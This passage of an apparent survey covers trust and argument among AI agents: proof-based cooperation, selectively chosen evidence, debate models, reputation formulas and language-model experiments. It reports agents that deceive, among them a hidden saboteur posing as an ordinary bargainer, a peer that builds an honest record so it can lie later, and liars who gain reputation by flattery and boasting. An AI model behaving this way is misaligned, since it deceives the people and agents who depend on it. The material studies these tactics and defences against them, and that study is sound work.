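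1. Anyone who reads the code can prove that if there is a proof of at most *k* characters that both robots will map, then both will map, because both will find it.
2. Logic makes it possible to write a sentence that refers to itself. Let Ψ be the sentence "If this sentence has a short proof, both robots will map."
3. Suppose Ψ does have a short proof. The proof system can confirm that this proof exists and combine that fact with Ψ to derive that both robots will map. If *k* is large, the whole derivation fits within *k* characters, so by step 1 both robots will map.
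4. Step 3 has established that if Ψ has a short proof, both robots will map. This is exactly what Ψ asserts, so Ψ is now proved.
5. That proof of Ψ is itself short, so both robots will map.

"Short" here means below a limit that grows with *k*, but more slowly than *k* does. The proof in step 4 grows only with the number of digits in *k*, so its length is under the limit whenever *k* is large enough.

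The two programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same language, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will. A program that is going to defect can't cheat FairBot, because FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate and so defects too.

Critch and colleagues also examined a more generous program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because the five steps also work with "defect" in place of "map". Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first adopt the rule that requires proof of cooperation.

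Agents can still usually cooperate when their choices are slightly random. Suppose each agent cooperates with probability *q* once it has proved that the other will cooperate with probability at least *q*. Then both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 80 per cent if *q* is 0.9.

The requirements are still demanding. A robot must run the same code it shows, and another firm's robot may have to trust whoever inspected the machine to confirm this. The proof system must be sound. The code must also be easy to reason about, since FairBot defects against programs that are too tangled to analyse, even if they would have cooperated. A language-model agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, so there may be no short proof of what it will do. Finally, searching for a proof by trying every string in alphabetical order takes impossibly long. Critch and colleagues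 point out that the search would finish at once if the right proof came first in the order. The other agent could in principle supply that proof, since it doesn't matter who wrote it.

Even then the robots have proved only what they will do. That a robot will send a map does not make the map accurate.

### Why most arguments are only partly checkable

The map's accuracy depends on what the robot saw, and the premises of most everyday arguments also depend on what some agent observed. As with the failing battery, the listener may be able to check the reasoning but not the observation, and most observations leave no unforgeable record.

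Checking also takes time and equipment. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent a computer with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The proof was checkable in principle, but not in the sense used here for someone with an ordinary computer. Similarly, a robot with ten minutes of charge left may be unable to check much shorter arguments.

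A difficulty remains even when every premise is true and every record is genuine, because the speaker chooses which ones to present. Suppose the speaker is a robot that wants the west corridor to itself, so it tries to persuade another robot to use the east one. The east corridor is either mostly clear (clear on two trips out of three) or mostly blocked (clear on one trip out of three), and the listener considers these equally likely. The speaker has an unforgeable record of each of its six trips through the east corridor. It sends two of them, both showing a clear corridor.

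A naive listener treats the two records as typical. Two clear trips have a probability of (2/3)² = 4/9 if the corridor is mostly clear and (1/3)² = 1/9 if it is mostly blocked. The odds are four to one, so the listener becomes 80 per cent confident that the corridor is mostly clear.

A more careful listener asks how likely the speaker was to have two such records to send. Say that a message has room for only two and that the speaker always sends clear ones if it can. Out of six trips, it would have at least two clear ones with probability 0.98 if the corridor is mostly clear, and 0.65 if it is mostly blocked. The listener's confidence should therefore be

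0.98 / (0.98 + 0.65) = 0.60

Now suppose there was room for all six records. A speaker that wanted to persuade would have sent every clear record it had, so the corridor must have been blocked on the four missing trips. Two clear trips out of six are four times as likely if the corridor is mostly blocked, so the listener's confidence should fall to 20 per cent.

| How the speaker came to send two clear records | Confidence that the corridor is mostly clear |
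|---|---|
| They were the only two it had | 80% |
| It picked them from six, with room for two | 60% |
| It picked them from twenty, with room for two | 50% |
| It sent every clear record it had out of six | 20% |

The rows contain the same evidence but differ in how the speaker selected it, which the listener usually cannot check. One remedy is for the listener to choose which evidence to see. If it asks for the records of the first and fourth trips and both are clear, its 80 per cent figure is justified.

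### Consensus among the ill-informed

The selection of arguments can mislead a group even when nobody means to deceive. In *Ill-informed Consensus or Truthful Disagreement?*, Stein, Romeijn and Mäs (2025) simulated groups of six agents choosing between three options. Such a group could be six robots, three from each of two firms, picking a site for a shared charger. Site A is best for the first firm and worst for the second, site B is the reverse, and site C is second best for both.

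There are 90 arguments, 30 for each site, each weighted by how much it matters to each firm. Someone who knew all 90 would value the best site at 1 + *d*, the middle one at 1 and the worst at 1 − *d*, where *d* measures how far the firms' interests diverge. At first, each robot holds only 15 arguments, chosen at random, and favours whichever site those support most strongly. One robot then shares an argument with another, which adds the argument's weight to its total for that site. The simulation repeats these exchanges until all six robots favour the same site or agreement has become impossible.

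With full information the two firms would never agree, so any consensus means some robots are mistaken about what suits them. Stein and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which arguments to share. *Advocates* tend to argue for the site they currently favour. *Diplomats* do the same, but never argue for the site their listener likes least. The table shows the share of 1,000 simulated groups that reached a consensus.

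| | Interests diverge slightly (*d* = 0.2) | Interests diverge strongly (*d* = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates | 95% | 8% |
| Diplomats | 16% | 41% |

When interests diverge only slightly, the arguments each robot is given at the start largely determine what it favours. If most of the group happens to favour site B at first, advocates circulate more arguments for B and win over the rest. Diplomats break this cycle because they don't argue for B when even one robot that dislikes it can hear them. When interests diverge strongly, most robots know from the start what suits them. Advocates then reach a deadlock, while diplomats keep steering towards the compromise, site C, and everyone may eventually come to believe it is the best.

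These agents are much simpler than language models. Like the naive listener in the corridor example, they add up whatever they hear without accounting for why they are hearing it. Even so, the result gives designers a reason to be careful with the common rule of stopping a discussion as soon as everyone agrees. In this model, the groups that agreed would have disagreed again if they had kept talking. Stein and colleagues do not say that stopping at that point is always bad, because in an emergency a poorly informed decision may be better than none.

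### Debate by elimination

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (Handfield, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents a model which suggests that debaters need more than logic to do well. Each of two debaters holds a position, which is a combination of views on three propositions, *p*, *q* and *r*. One of the eight possible positions is the truth. The debaters take turns presenting arguments. Each argument eliminates positions, whereas arguments in the graphs used in formal argumentation attack other arguments. For example, "*p*, therefore *q*" eliminates the two positions in which *p* is true and *q* is false. A debater whose position is eliminated moves to a remaining one that requires as few changes of mind as possible.

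A valid argument can take a debater further from the truth. Suppose *p*, *q* and *r* are all true, and a debater believes *p* and *r* but not *q*. After hearing "*p*, therefore *q*", it can accept *q*, which makes it right about all three, or give up *p*, which leaves it right about one proposition instead of two. Either response changes one belief, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

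Handfield and colleagues assume that debaters want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each one's payoff is

*u* = *w* × (true beliefs at the end) − (changes of mind along the way)

where *w* is how much it cares about truth. For an artificial agent, the second term might stand for the effort of redoing plans based on the old belief.

A debater can help by arguing from its own beliefs to a conclusion it rejects. This exposes a conflict in its own position and forces it to change that position, but it also clears away false positions for both debaters. Handfield and colleagues call such a strategy bold. When *w* is high, at 9.5 in one set of calculations, both debaters do best by being bold. At 4.5, one debater is bold while the other is tempted to free-ride by arguing in a way that is less likely to upset its own beliefs, and together they learn less than they could. At 2.5, they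 face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each prefers to argue only from its own beliefs to other things it believes. In a narrow range, debaters that care more about truth even end up with less accurate beliefs, because each has to randomize between strategies and the balance shifts towards the less helpful ones.

The debaters in these calculations fall short because each would rather the other did the uncomfortable part of the work, even though they never lie or accept a bad argument.

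### Can argument replace trust?

Dan Sperber and colleagues call the abilities people use to avoid being misinformed *epistemic vigilance*. People can check the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or the content, by asking whether the message is believable whoever sent it. Listeners mostly have to check the source of an assertion, but an argument lets them check more of the content. Sperber's co-author Hugo Mercier concluded in 2016 that exchanging arguments lets messages get through "even in the absence of sufficient trust". A listener that would not take the speaker's word can evaluate the reasons instead.

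Dutilh Novaes (2020), in *The Role of Trust in Argumentation*, disagrees. She treats argument as a kind of exchange, in which people have limited time and attention and choose whom to deal with. She describes three stages. A speaker must first come to the listener's attention. The listener then decides, largely on the basis of trust, whether the speaker is worth engaging with, and only after that examines the argument. If the listener decides not to engage, it never examines the speaker's reasons, however good they are. She gives the example of vaccine refusal, where scientific arguments do little to persuade people who distrust the drug industry, though many of them still trust their own doctor.

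Her second point is that someone who says "A, therefore B" asserts both A and B, and also that A supports B. A listener may need special knowledge to judge whether A supports B, and people judge such links badly even when they have it. She adds that arguing can reduce trust. In simulations by Erik Olsson, agents that trusted each other but held different views trusted each other less after deliberating.

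Dutilh Novaes does not claim that argument always requires trust, since people debate political opponents they distrust. Her claim is about exchanges from which the listener hopes to learn something. The example of the goal behind the wall, from the previous section, helps to show how much of the dispute is a matter of degree. There, a listener that cannot check gets 1 + 2*p* on average if it believes a message that is true with probability *p*, and 2 if it disbelieves it. A listener that can check gets 3 when the message is true and 2 when it is false, which averages

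3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The check is therefore worth *p* when *p* is below one half, and 1 − *p* when it is above. It is worth most when *p* is one half and the listener has no idea whether to believe the speaker. If checking reduces the listener's payoff by 0.2, the listener should check only when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Above that range it should rely on the speaker, and below it the listener should ignore the message.

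Mercier's view fits the middle of the range, where reasons lead an agent to accept a message it would not accept on the speaker's word alone, and Dutilh Novaes's fits the bottom. The easier the check, the wider the middle becomes, and for a proof that a computer can verify in seconds it covers almost the whole range. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took more effort to check. Nobody had to trust Alpöge to accept it, but dozens of people had to decide that 17 million lines were worth a day of their time, and they might not have done so for a stranger.

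### When to refuse an argument

In that calculation, a reliable check that takes no effort never leaves the listener worse off. An agent that refuses to look at an argument at all therefore needs a reason, such as the effort of looking or the risk of drawing the wrong conclusion.

The corridor example shows how the second can happen. Suppose the payoffs are the same as at the wall: 3 for taking the east corridor if it is mostly clear, 1 for taking it if it is mostly blocked, and 2 for going west. A listener that initially believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the east corridor is mostly clear will go west. If it is naive, the two hand-picked records raise its confidence to 63 per cent and it goes east. Its confidence should have risen only to 39 per cent, which makes going east worth about 1.8 on average, less than the 2 for going west, so it would have done better not to look. A listener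 that allows for selection can look at the records safely and still go west. Refusing to look is sensible for an agent that knows it cannot correct for selection.

Handfield and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Their debaters can also refuse to debate, which ends the exchange for both and leaves each with half its beliefs correct on average. Mutual refusal is always an equilibrium, since an agent gains nothing by offering to debate one that refuses. If debaters never accept invalid arguments, there are usually better equilibria, unless the debaters care little about truth. But if they sometimes accept an invalid argument, doing so eliminates the true position in this model, and every later argument can lead them further astray. Bold debaters suffer most because they never stop arguing. With substantial error rates, refusing becomes the best choice over much of the range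 that Handfield and colleagues examined. How often language models accept bad arguments is therefore an important question for experiments.

Just opening a message can be dangerous for a program. Before compiling Anthropic's proof, Xena's author put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, because code written by an AI could in theory delete files. The people who verified the Riemann hypothesis ran their final checks on a copy of the proof that could not execute anything. An agent can likewise insist that arguments arrive in a form it can check without acting on them, but it then has to ignore any that don't fit that form.

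Most arguments about what to value or whom to support are hard for an agent to check for itself. If one agent is far better at persuading than another is at checking, the weaker one cannot tell whether it is hearing good reasons or a skilful selection, and finding the argument convincing is no evidence either way. It may be safest to discuss such questions only within small groups whose members already trust each other, but each group would then miss the others' discoveries, including good arguments it would never have thought of. The groups could agree to avoid certain kinds of manipulation before they grow suspicious of each other. They could also work separately for a while and compare conclusions later, though by then no group could be sure that the others had not spent the time learning to manipulate it.

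## How can an agent weigh an argument by its trust in the source?

An agent that cannot check an argument itself can still consider who is making it. It then has to estimate how far to trust the speaker and let that estimate affect its decision. In recent experiments, language models were much better at estimating trust than at using the estimate in their decisions.

### Arguments as a graph

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments survive a dispute without looking at what they say. One needs to know only which arguments attack which. Arisaka, Hagiwara and Ito (2019), in *Formulating Manipulable Argumentation with Intra-/Inter-Agent Preferences*, restate the main definitions:

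- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if none of them attacks another.
- It *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- It is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- It is *preferred* if it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it.

A dispute can have several preferred sets of arguments. A cautious agent accepts only the arguments in all of them, while a less cautious one accepts any argument in at least one.

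For example, a delivery robot has to choose between the east and west corridors, and three other robots offer advice:

- A, from the first robot: "Go east, because it's the shorter way."
- B, from the second: "The east corridor is blocked, because I saw crates across it."
- C, from the third: "The second robot can't have seen any crates, because its camera is broken."

C attacks B, and B attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so the listener accepts it. C defeats B, which was the only objection to A, so the listener accepts A as well and goes east.

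Now suppose the listener trusts the second robot more than the third. *A Dynamic Model of Trust in Dialogues*, by Ogunniye, Toniolo and Oren, uses a rule that reverses any attack by a less trusted source on a more trusted one, so B now attacks C. If the listener trusts the first two robots equally, B still attacks A. The listener therefore accepts only B and goes west.

If the listener simply deleted the distrusted attack, nothing would attack B or C, and the listener would accept both that the second robot saw crates and that it couldn't have seen any.

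| Treatment of C's attack on B | Remaining attacks | Accepted arguments | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts in full | C on B, B on A | A and C | East |
| Deleted | B on A | B and C, which conflict | West |
| Reversed | B on C, B on A | B | West |

The rule ignores how good an argument is and how much more the listener trusts one robot than the other. If the camera is broken, the third robot cannot get its warning accepted. A listener should therefore apply the rule only to claims it cannot check. Here it could ask the second robot for a new photograph before dismissing the third robot's warning.

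### Reasons for trusting a source

An agent can also argue about whether a source deserves its trust. *Argument schemes for reasoning about trust* lists thirteen patterns for such arguments, each with *critical questions* for testing whether the pattern applies. The table shows four of these patterns.

| Reason to trust an agent | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| It has been reliable in my own dealings with it | Is this really the same agent? Has it behaved well only so that it can deceive me later? |
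| It has a good reputation | Has anyone manipulated the reputation? Is it relevant here? |
| It is an expert | Is there proof? Do other experts agree? Does it gain from what it said? |
| It would lose too much standing if it lied | Does it have any standing to lose, and does it care? Could anyone expose it? |

Two further questions apply to every pattern: whether the trust was earned in the same kind of situation, and whether the harm from misplaced trust would be small enough to risk. An unfavourable answer can be added to Dung's graph as an attack. If the listener trusts the second robot because of its past reports, "its firm replaced its software last night" attacks that reason. Identity is a particular problem with programs, because they can change completely while keeping the same name. A program that can return under a new name also has little reputation to lose.

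Some of the thirteen patterns don't depend on the other agent's character. For example, someone who is lost and late for a meeting may follow a stranger's directions because wandering about would be worse. In the terms used here, the person has a reason to rely on the stranger but not to trust them.

### Trust that changes during a discussion

Ogunniye and colleagues let listeners revise their trust rankings as a discussion goes on. They divide a dialogue into rounds, each about one claim. Agents can assert, contradict or retract arguments, and everyone can see which arguments each agent currently stands by. After each round, listeners trust an agent less if it contradicted itself, failed to defend an argument against attack, or kept retracting what it had said. Each listener decides how serious each fault is.

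In one example, three agents discuss the death penalty. The first argues for it, but then contradicts itself by making a point that supports an objection to its claim. The second raises an objection that it cannot defend. The third considers a failure to defend worse than a contradiction, so it ranks the second agent below the first. In the next round, both fail to defend an argument, but only the second has another argument that nobody has defeated, so the third now ranks it above the first.

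Under these rules, a listener that catches an agent in a lie discounts that agent's later arguments until the agent regains trust. Regaining trust can be hard, because a distrusted agent's attacks no longer succeed against more trusted agents. The distrusted agent is therefore less able to defend itself and may lose still more trust.

These faults are also weak evidence of lying, because honest agents retract arguments when they learn something and careful liars stay consistent. Arisaka and colleagues show both problems in the party game Mafia. Three players remain: a killer, a detective who knows everyone's role, and a civilian who knows only her own. The civilian guesses that the detective is the killer. The detective then reveals his role and accuses the killer, who claims to be the real detective and accuses him in return. An earlier method of detecting deception looked for contradictions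 among a speaker's own claims. If the civilian now changes her mind, that method would wrongly identify her as a deceiver, and it would miss the killer, whose false claims are consistent.

Arisaka and colleagues give known facts priority over everything else. The detective knows what the killer knows, so he can compare the killer's public claims with what the killer must believe. If nothing matches, he can be certain that the killer is deceiving people. The civilian has no such facts, so she can choose between two coherent stories, each a preferred set, only by how much she trusts each player. If she remembers the detective lying in earlier games, she will believe the killer.

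Listeners use trust only after the detection step, because using it during detection would bias the result. It helps them decide between conflicting claims that they cannot settle with the facts they have. A killer who expects to play again can still exploit this and avoid losing trust by saying something too vague to disprove.

### Counting good and bad conduct

These models leave open how to calculate trust from an agent's past conduct. A common method is the *beta reputation system*, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail proposed in 2002. After *r* good and *s* bad observations,

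trust = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A stranger starts with a trust score of one half. One kept promise raises the score to two thirds, and a record of eight kept promises and two broken ones gives 9/12, or 0.75. The formula is the mean of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is. The full curve also shows how certain the score is. An agent that has kept 99 promises and broken 49 scores two thirds, the same as an agent that has kept its only promise, but the listener can be far surer of the first agent's score.

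Old conduct may be a poor guide to an agent that has changed. The system therefore multiplies both counts by a forgetting factor, γ, before adding each new observation:

*r* ← γ*r* + new good observations
*s* ← γ*s* + new bad observations

Suppose a robot promises every day to leave the charger on time, keeps its promise for ten days, and then starts to break it.

| Forgetting factor | Trust after ten kept promises | Trust after three broken ones | Broken promises needed to bring trust below one half |
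|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no forgetting) | 0.92 | 0.73 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 2 |

Faster forgetting helps the listener notice the change, but it also limits how much trust an agent can earn. With a factor of 0.9, trust cannot exceed 11/12 no matter how long the agent behaves well. Trust also fades without contact. If the robot disappeared after its ten good days and the listener kept discounting daily, trust would fall from 0.88 to 0.64 in twenty days.

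Debenham and Sierra (2008), in *Unifying Trust, Honour and Reliability*, justify this kind of fading with the example of a customer who stops buying meat from a butcher and gradually becomes unsure whether the butcher still keeps promises. They measure trust, meaning whether an agent carries out its contracts, separately from honour, meaning the integrity of the information and promises it offers in argument. A broken promise about red meat should also lower expectations about poultry, but have less effect on expectations about goods that have less in common with red meat.

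The beta formula counts every observation equally, so an agent could build up a good score by keeping minor promises and then break an important one.

### When agents lie about who is honest

An agent may have to ask others about a stranger, and they may lie. Enßlin, Kainz and Bœhm (2021), in *Theoretical Modeling of Communication Dynamics*, built a simulation called the Reputation Game to study this. Its agents talk only about how honest each of them is.

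In the basic set-up, an agent called Black tells the truth 97 per cent of the time, Cyan 80 per cent and Red 27 per cent. Each agent keeps a beta distribution for the honesty of every agent, including itself. When agents lie, they usually praise themselves and their friends and criticise their enemies. They count another agent as a friend if it has spoken more favourably of them than most agents have. Listeners suspect claims that differ a lot from their own opinions, so liars stay close to what they think the listener already believes. Agents "blush" at about one lie in ten, which reveals the lie.

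Agents that could not hear each other and noticed only the blushes still worked out roughly who was honest. Listening to each other made their estimates more accurate. In one run, however, all three agents, including Cyan itself, became certain that Cyan was less honest than it was, even though Cyan could observe all of its own statements. When agents pass opinions around like this, they can count the same evidence several times unless they trace where it came from.

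In another test, Red repeatedly told three completely honest agents that it was almost perfectly honest. Listeners soon believed this if they did not consider how extreme the claim was. More critical listeners recognised it as a probable lie, and those not already inclined to trust Red trusted it even less. But these critical listeners judged how surprising a message was by comparing it with the last ten surprises. After five rounds of boasting, extreme claims no longer stood out, and Red's reputation began to rise. The listener that had been most suspicious was the most vulnerable, because the boasts had surprised it most and so distorted its standard of comparison more than the others'.

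Talking to each other gave the listeners some protection against Red's propaganda, but one of them fell out with the other two and came to believe Red more than it had alone. The best defence was to model what Red believed and what it wanted others to believe. A listener that did this eventually recognised the propaganda and convinced the others.

The simulation is chaotic, so a single run shows only what can happen. *Manipulative communication in humans and machines*, from the Max Planck Institute for Astrophysics, describes results from a hundred runs. Flattery reliably helped a constant liar, especially when the liar flattered other dishonest agents, which then praised it in their own frequent lies. Boasting to highly respected agents was riskier, but often earned a liar an excellent reputation. Some liars came to believe they were honest. When no agent used a special strategy, the group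 often considered Black, the most honest agent, quite dishonest, because its opinions differed so much from everyone else's that they looked like lies.

These agents' only evidence is gossip, blushes and knowledge of their own lies. A robot that can later see whether a corridor was blocked has better evidence and should be harder to fool.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents that could judge each other by their conduct. In TASMAN, their negotiation framework, five parties negotiate five issues in a project, with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible deals. Each party privately scores the options and has a minimum total it should accept. A deal passes if at least four parties support it, and if none passes within fifteen rounds, the game ends without a deal. The same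 parties play twenty games in a row, and the negotiators carry only their trust in each other from one game to the next.

One party, the saboteur, secretly wants every negotiation to fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. It is hard to identify because one or two of the honest parties are "hard bargainers", which also reject acceptable deals in the hope of better ones. Every game has at least seven deals that would satisfy all four honest parties, who can pass a deal without the saboteur's vote.

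After each game, the agents read the public record and update their trust in one of three ways:

- *Beta reputation.* The model counts each party's good and bad acts, such as fulfilling a commitment or raising a new objection as soon as others have met the old one. A program then applies the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. Each game with any evidence adds a total of one observation, split between good and bad.
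- *Rubric.* The model scores five kinds of behaviour. These include how often a party's vote helped to sink a deal that was one vote short, how much support its own proposals won, and how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities.
- *Free-form.* The model chooses its own criteria. It mostly looks at whether a party is consistent and willing to compromise.

For the rubric and free-form methods, the new trust score is 70 per cent of the old one plus 30 per cent of the score for the latest game.

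Sarker and colleagues focused on two models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, because the other models either reached agreement nearly every time without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum. In the games with two hard bargainers, honest agents identified the saboteur quickly. By the fifth game, they scored it below every other party in 82.5 to 100 per cent of assessments. Across all twenty games, free-form assessment worked best for Gemini, at about 98 per cent, and the rubric worked best for Grok, at 95 to 97 per cent. Each model did much worse with the other's best method. Beta reputation came second for both but never fell below 89 per cent, which makes it the safest choice for an untested model.

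Identifying the saboteur did not by itself lead to more deals. When agents saw their trust scores without advice on using them, agreement did not rise significantly in any condition. Sarker and colleagues then told the agents how to use the scores when proposing and voting. With this advice, Grok agents' agreement rate was 9 to 23 percentage points higher than that of Grok agents without trust scores. The largest gain, from 45.5 to 68.5 per cent, was in games with one hard bargainer. Gemini agents' rate rose by at most 16 points, and did not rise significantly in games with two hard bargainers.

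The advice did not work without informative scores. When every score stayed at one half, agreement fell slightly in three of four cases. Random scores made no significant difference.

Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust-agreement gap*:

gap = best agreement rate the model could reach with the trust it has formed − rate it actually reaches

The best rate is the highest agreement rate that any instruction about using trust could produce. Nobody can try every instruction, but if one raises agreement by some amount, the gap is at least that large. Sarker and colleagues therefore took the scores that Grok agents had formed without advice and gave them to Grok agents that had received advice. The table shows agreement rates with one hard bargainer.

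| Method | Scores without advice | Same scores with advice | Gap is at least | Scores formed and used with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation | 35.5% | 66.0% | 30.5 points | 68.5% |
| Rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 28.0 points | 58.0% |
| Free-form | 45.0% | 61.5% | 16.5 points | 68.5% |

With beta reputation, 64.5 per cent of games failed without advice, so better use of the same scores could have prevented at least 47 per cent of the failures. Agents that also formed their scores while following the advice showed no significant further improvement. The gains therefore came from using trust better rather than from judging the other parties better. With two hard bargainers, the measured gap was only 3.5 to 8 points, which may be due to chance.

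The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. Typically, an honest party proposed a deal that would have satisfied all the honest parties, the saboteur rejected it, and one hard bargainer also rejected it while waiting for a better offer. The hard bargainer usually knew who the saboteur was, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of these cases that its own vote would decide the result because the saboteur would vote no. After receiving advice, Grok's hard bargainers more often reasoned that the saboteur would keep blocking, and settled. Gemini's usually ignored their trust scores or set them aside.

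Agents also relied on trust when they had little need to. Distrust of the proposer often led voters to doubt offers that met their minimum, even though they could calculate for themselves what a deal was worth. Distrust is a good reason to doubt a saboteur's claims about what other parties want, but a weaker reason to reject a deal whose value the voter can check.

The experiment had only one saboteur, and the agents received instructions about trust but no training in using it. Both models are lightweight, so stronger models might need less advice.

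### Training models to use track records

Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, trained models to use trust in a different task. A model answers a question after seeing the answers of several peers, which are other models. It also sees how each peer answered earlier questions, usually five.

Zhou and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, by rewarding it for correct answers. One of its two peers was always right and the other always wrong. When the model could read the peers' reasoning, it scored 86.5 per cent on a set of mathematics problems. The researchers then swapped the peers' behaviour on the final question, so that the previously reliable one was wrong. Accuracy fell only to 81.1 per cent, a much smaller drop than expected from a model that relied on track records. The model was mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the history.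 When both peers were wrong, it scored 48.7 per cent, well below the 64.9 per cent the same model scored when trained to work alone.

Epistemic Context Learning forces the model to consider the history first, by dividing the task into two stages:

1. The model sees only the peers' past answers. It writes a profile of each peer and names the most reliable. In training, it earns a reward of 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise.
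2. The model sees its own profiles, the new question and the peers' current answers, but no longer sees the history. In training, it earns a reward for a correct final answer.

The two stages must be separate because a model that is given everything at once can guess from the current answers which peer is reliable. Zhou and colleagues found that adding the reward for naming the reliable peer to ordinary one-stage training lowered accuracy on the mathematics problems from 73.0 to 62.2 per cent when peers gave answers without reasons. Two-stage training raised it to 81.1 per cent, and to 100 per cent when peers also gave reasons.

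A harder test used four peers, one that was always right and three that gave wrong answers with plausible reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects, and GPQA, which covers advanced science. The table compares models that saw only the current answers with models that used the two-stage method. Only the smallest model was trained, and the others followed the two stages without training.

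| Model | MMLU-Pro, current answers only | MMLU-Pro, two stages | GPQA, current answers only | GPQA, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 78.9% | 90.0% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3-30B | 81.1% | 92.2% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 98.9% | 90.0% | 95.0% |

With the two-stage method, Qwen 3-4B did better than a model almost eight times its size that ignored the history. But the GPQA test had only 40 questions, so a 2.5-point difference means only one more correct answer.

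The method helped less when all the peers were trying to answer correctly and differed only in ability. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on GPQA fell from 92.5 to 85.0 per cent. Its strongest peer was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash, which probably gave it little new information.

Models that use the two stages depend on track records, and the profiles steer them towards the trusted peer's reasoning when they are unsure. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the swap, so that the reliable peer was suddenly wrong, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent. They acknowledge the danger of relying too heavily on a peer that later fails or that an attacker takes over. A peer may also have planned the betrayal from the start, answering five questions honestly so that it can lie about the sixth, and until then its record is the same as an honest peer's.

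## What does a peer's argument do to a language model's reasoning?

A track record helps an agent decide how far to trust a peer before it considers the peer's reasons. Many groups of language-model agents have no track records and only read each other's arguments. Their designers hope that good arguments will persuade the agents more than bad ones.

*Multi-agent debate* is a procedure in which several language-model agents answer a question, read each other's answers and reasons, and revise. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the usual version:

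1. Each agent answers the question alone and explains its answer.
2. In each later round, every agent receives the question, its own last response and the other agents' last responses, and writes a new one.
3. After a fixed number of rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

Agreement at the end of a discussion adds evidence for an answer only if the agents didn't just copy one another. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so when they agree, they are right more than 98 per cent of the time. But if two of them copy the first, they always agree and are right only 80 per cent of the time. A reader who sees only the three matching answers can't tell which case it is.

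### Peer influence and second thoughts

An agent may also change its answer just because it had another chance to think. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) controlled for this with a condition they call reflection. The same agents answered the same questions for the same number of rounds, but saw only their own previous responses.

The 2,400 questions covered knowledge and reasoning, moral judgement, and whether to comply with risky requests. Of these, 1,700 had a reference answer. The other 700, such as whether legislators should face strict term limits, did not, so they could be used only to measure whether an agent changed its position. Each debate was between three copies of the same model, either Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B.

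Batra and colleagues first tested when an agent's new answer appeared. They took responses in which an agent had changed its answer, deleted all the written reasoning, and made the agent answer immediately after reading the round's messages. They then checked whether this forced answer matched the new answer the agent had given after reasoning.

| Model | New answer already present, debate | New answer already present, reflection |
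|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma | 48.5% | 12.6% |

So in roughly half to two thirds of the changes made in debate, one could identify the new answer before the agent had written any reasoning. The explanation that followed probably elaborated a choice the agent had already made. On Qwen, putting neutral filler in place of the missing reasoning hardly affected the gap between debate and reflection. Using reasoning about a different question instead shrank the gap from 43 points to 4.6, but this result is harder to interpret because the change came mostly from the reflection figure rising to 48 per cent.

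None of this means the agents ignored their peers' arguments. A language model processes text as it reads, so it could have weighed an argument before writing anything. But an agent's account of why it changed its mind is weak evidence of the real cause.

### What in the message moves the reader

To measure influence more finely, Batra and colleagues compared the probabilities an agent gave to its peer's answer, Y, and to its own previous answer, X:

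*m* = log *p*(Y) − log *p*(X)

An increase of 0.69 in *m* doubles the odds of Y against X. On Qwen, showing only the peer's final answer raised *m* by 0.59, and showing only its reasoning raised it by 1.31. In terms of odds, the bare answer multiplied them by about 1.8 and the reasoning by about 3.7. The reasoning's share of the influence was

1.31 / (0.59 + 1.31) = 69%

The figure for Gemma was 60 per cent. The division is less exact for Gemma and Llama because the two effects did not add up to the effect of the whole message. Reasoning tends to reveal its answer even without the last line, so the 69 per cent is not due purely to the force of the argument.

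The label on a text also affected *m*. When Batra and colleagues presented a peer's response, unchanged, as the agent's own earlier one, *m* moved towards that response by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed *m* by about 0.03 at most. The peer was a copy of the same model, so the label was not evidence of who was more competent.

In another test, a short description introduced the peer as either a professor in the field or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. The table shows how much these descriptions changed *m*.

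| Comparison | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor instead of ordinary person, record unknown | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |
| Strong record instead of poor, ordinary person | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| Professor with a poor record instead of no description | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

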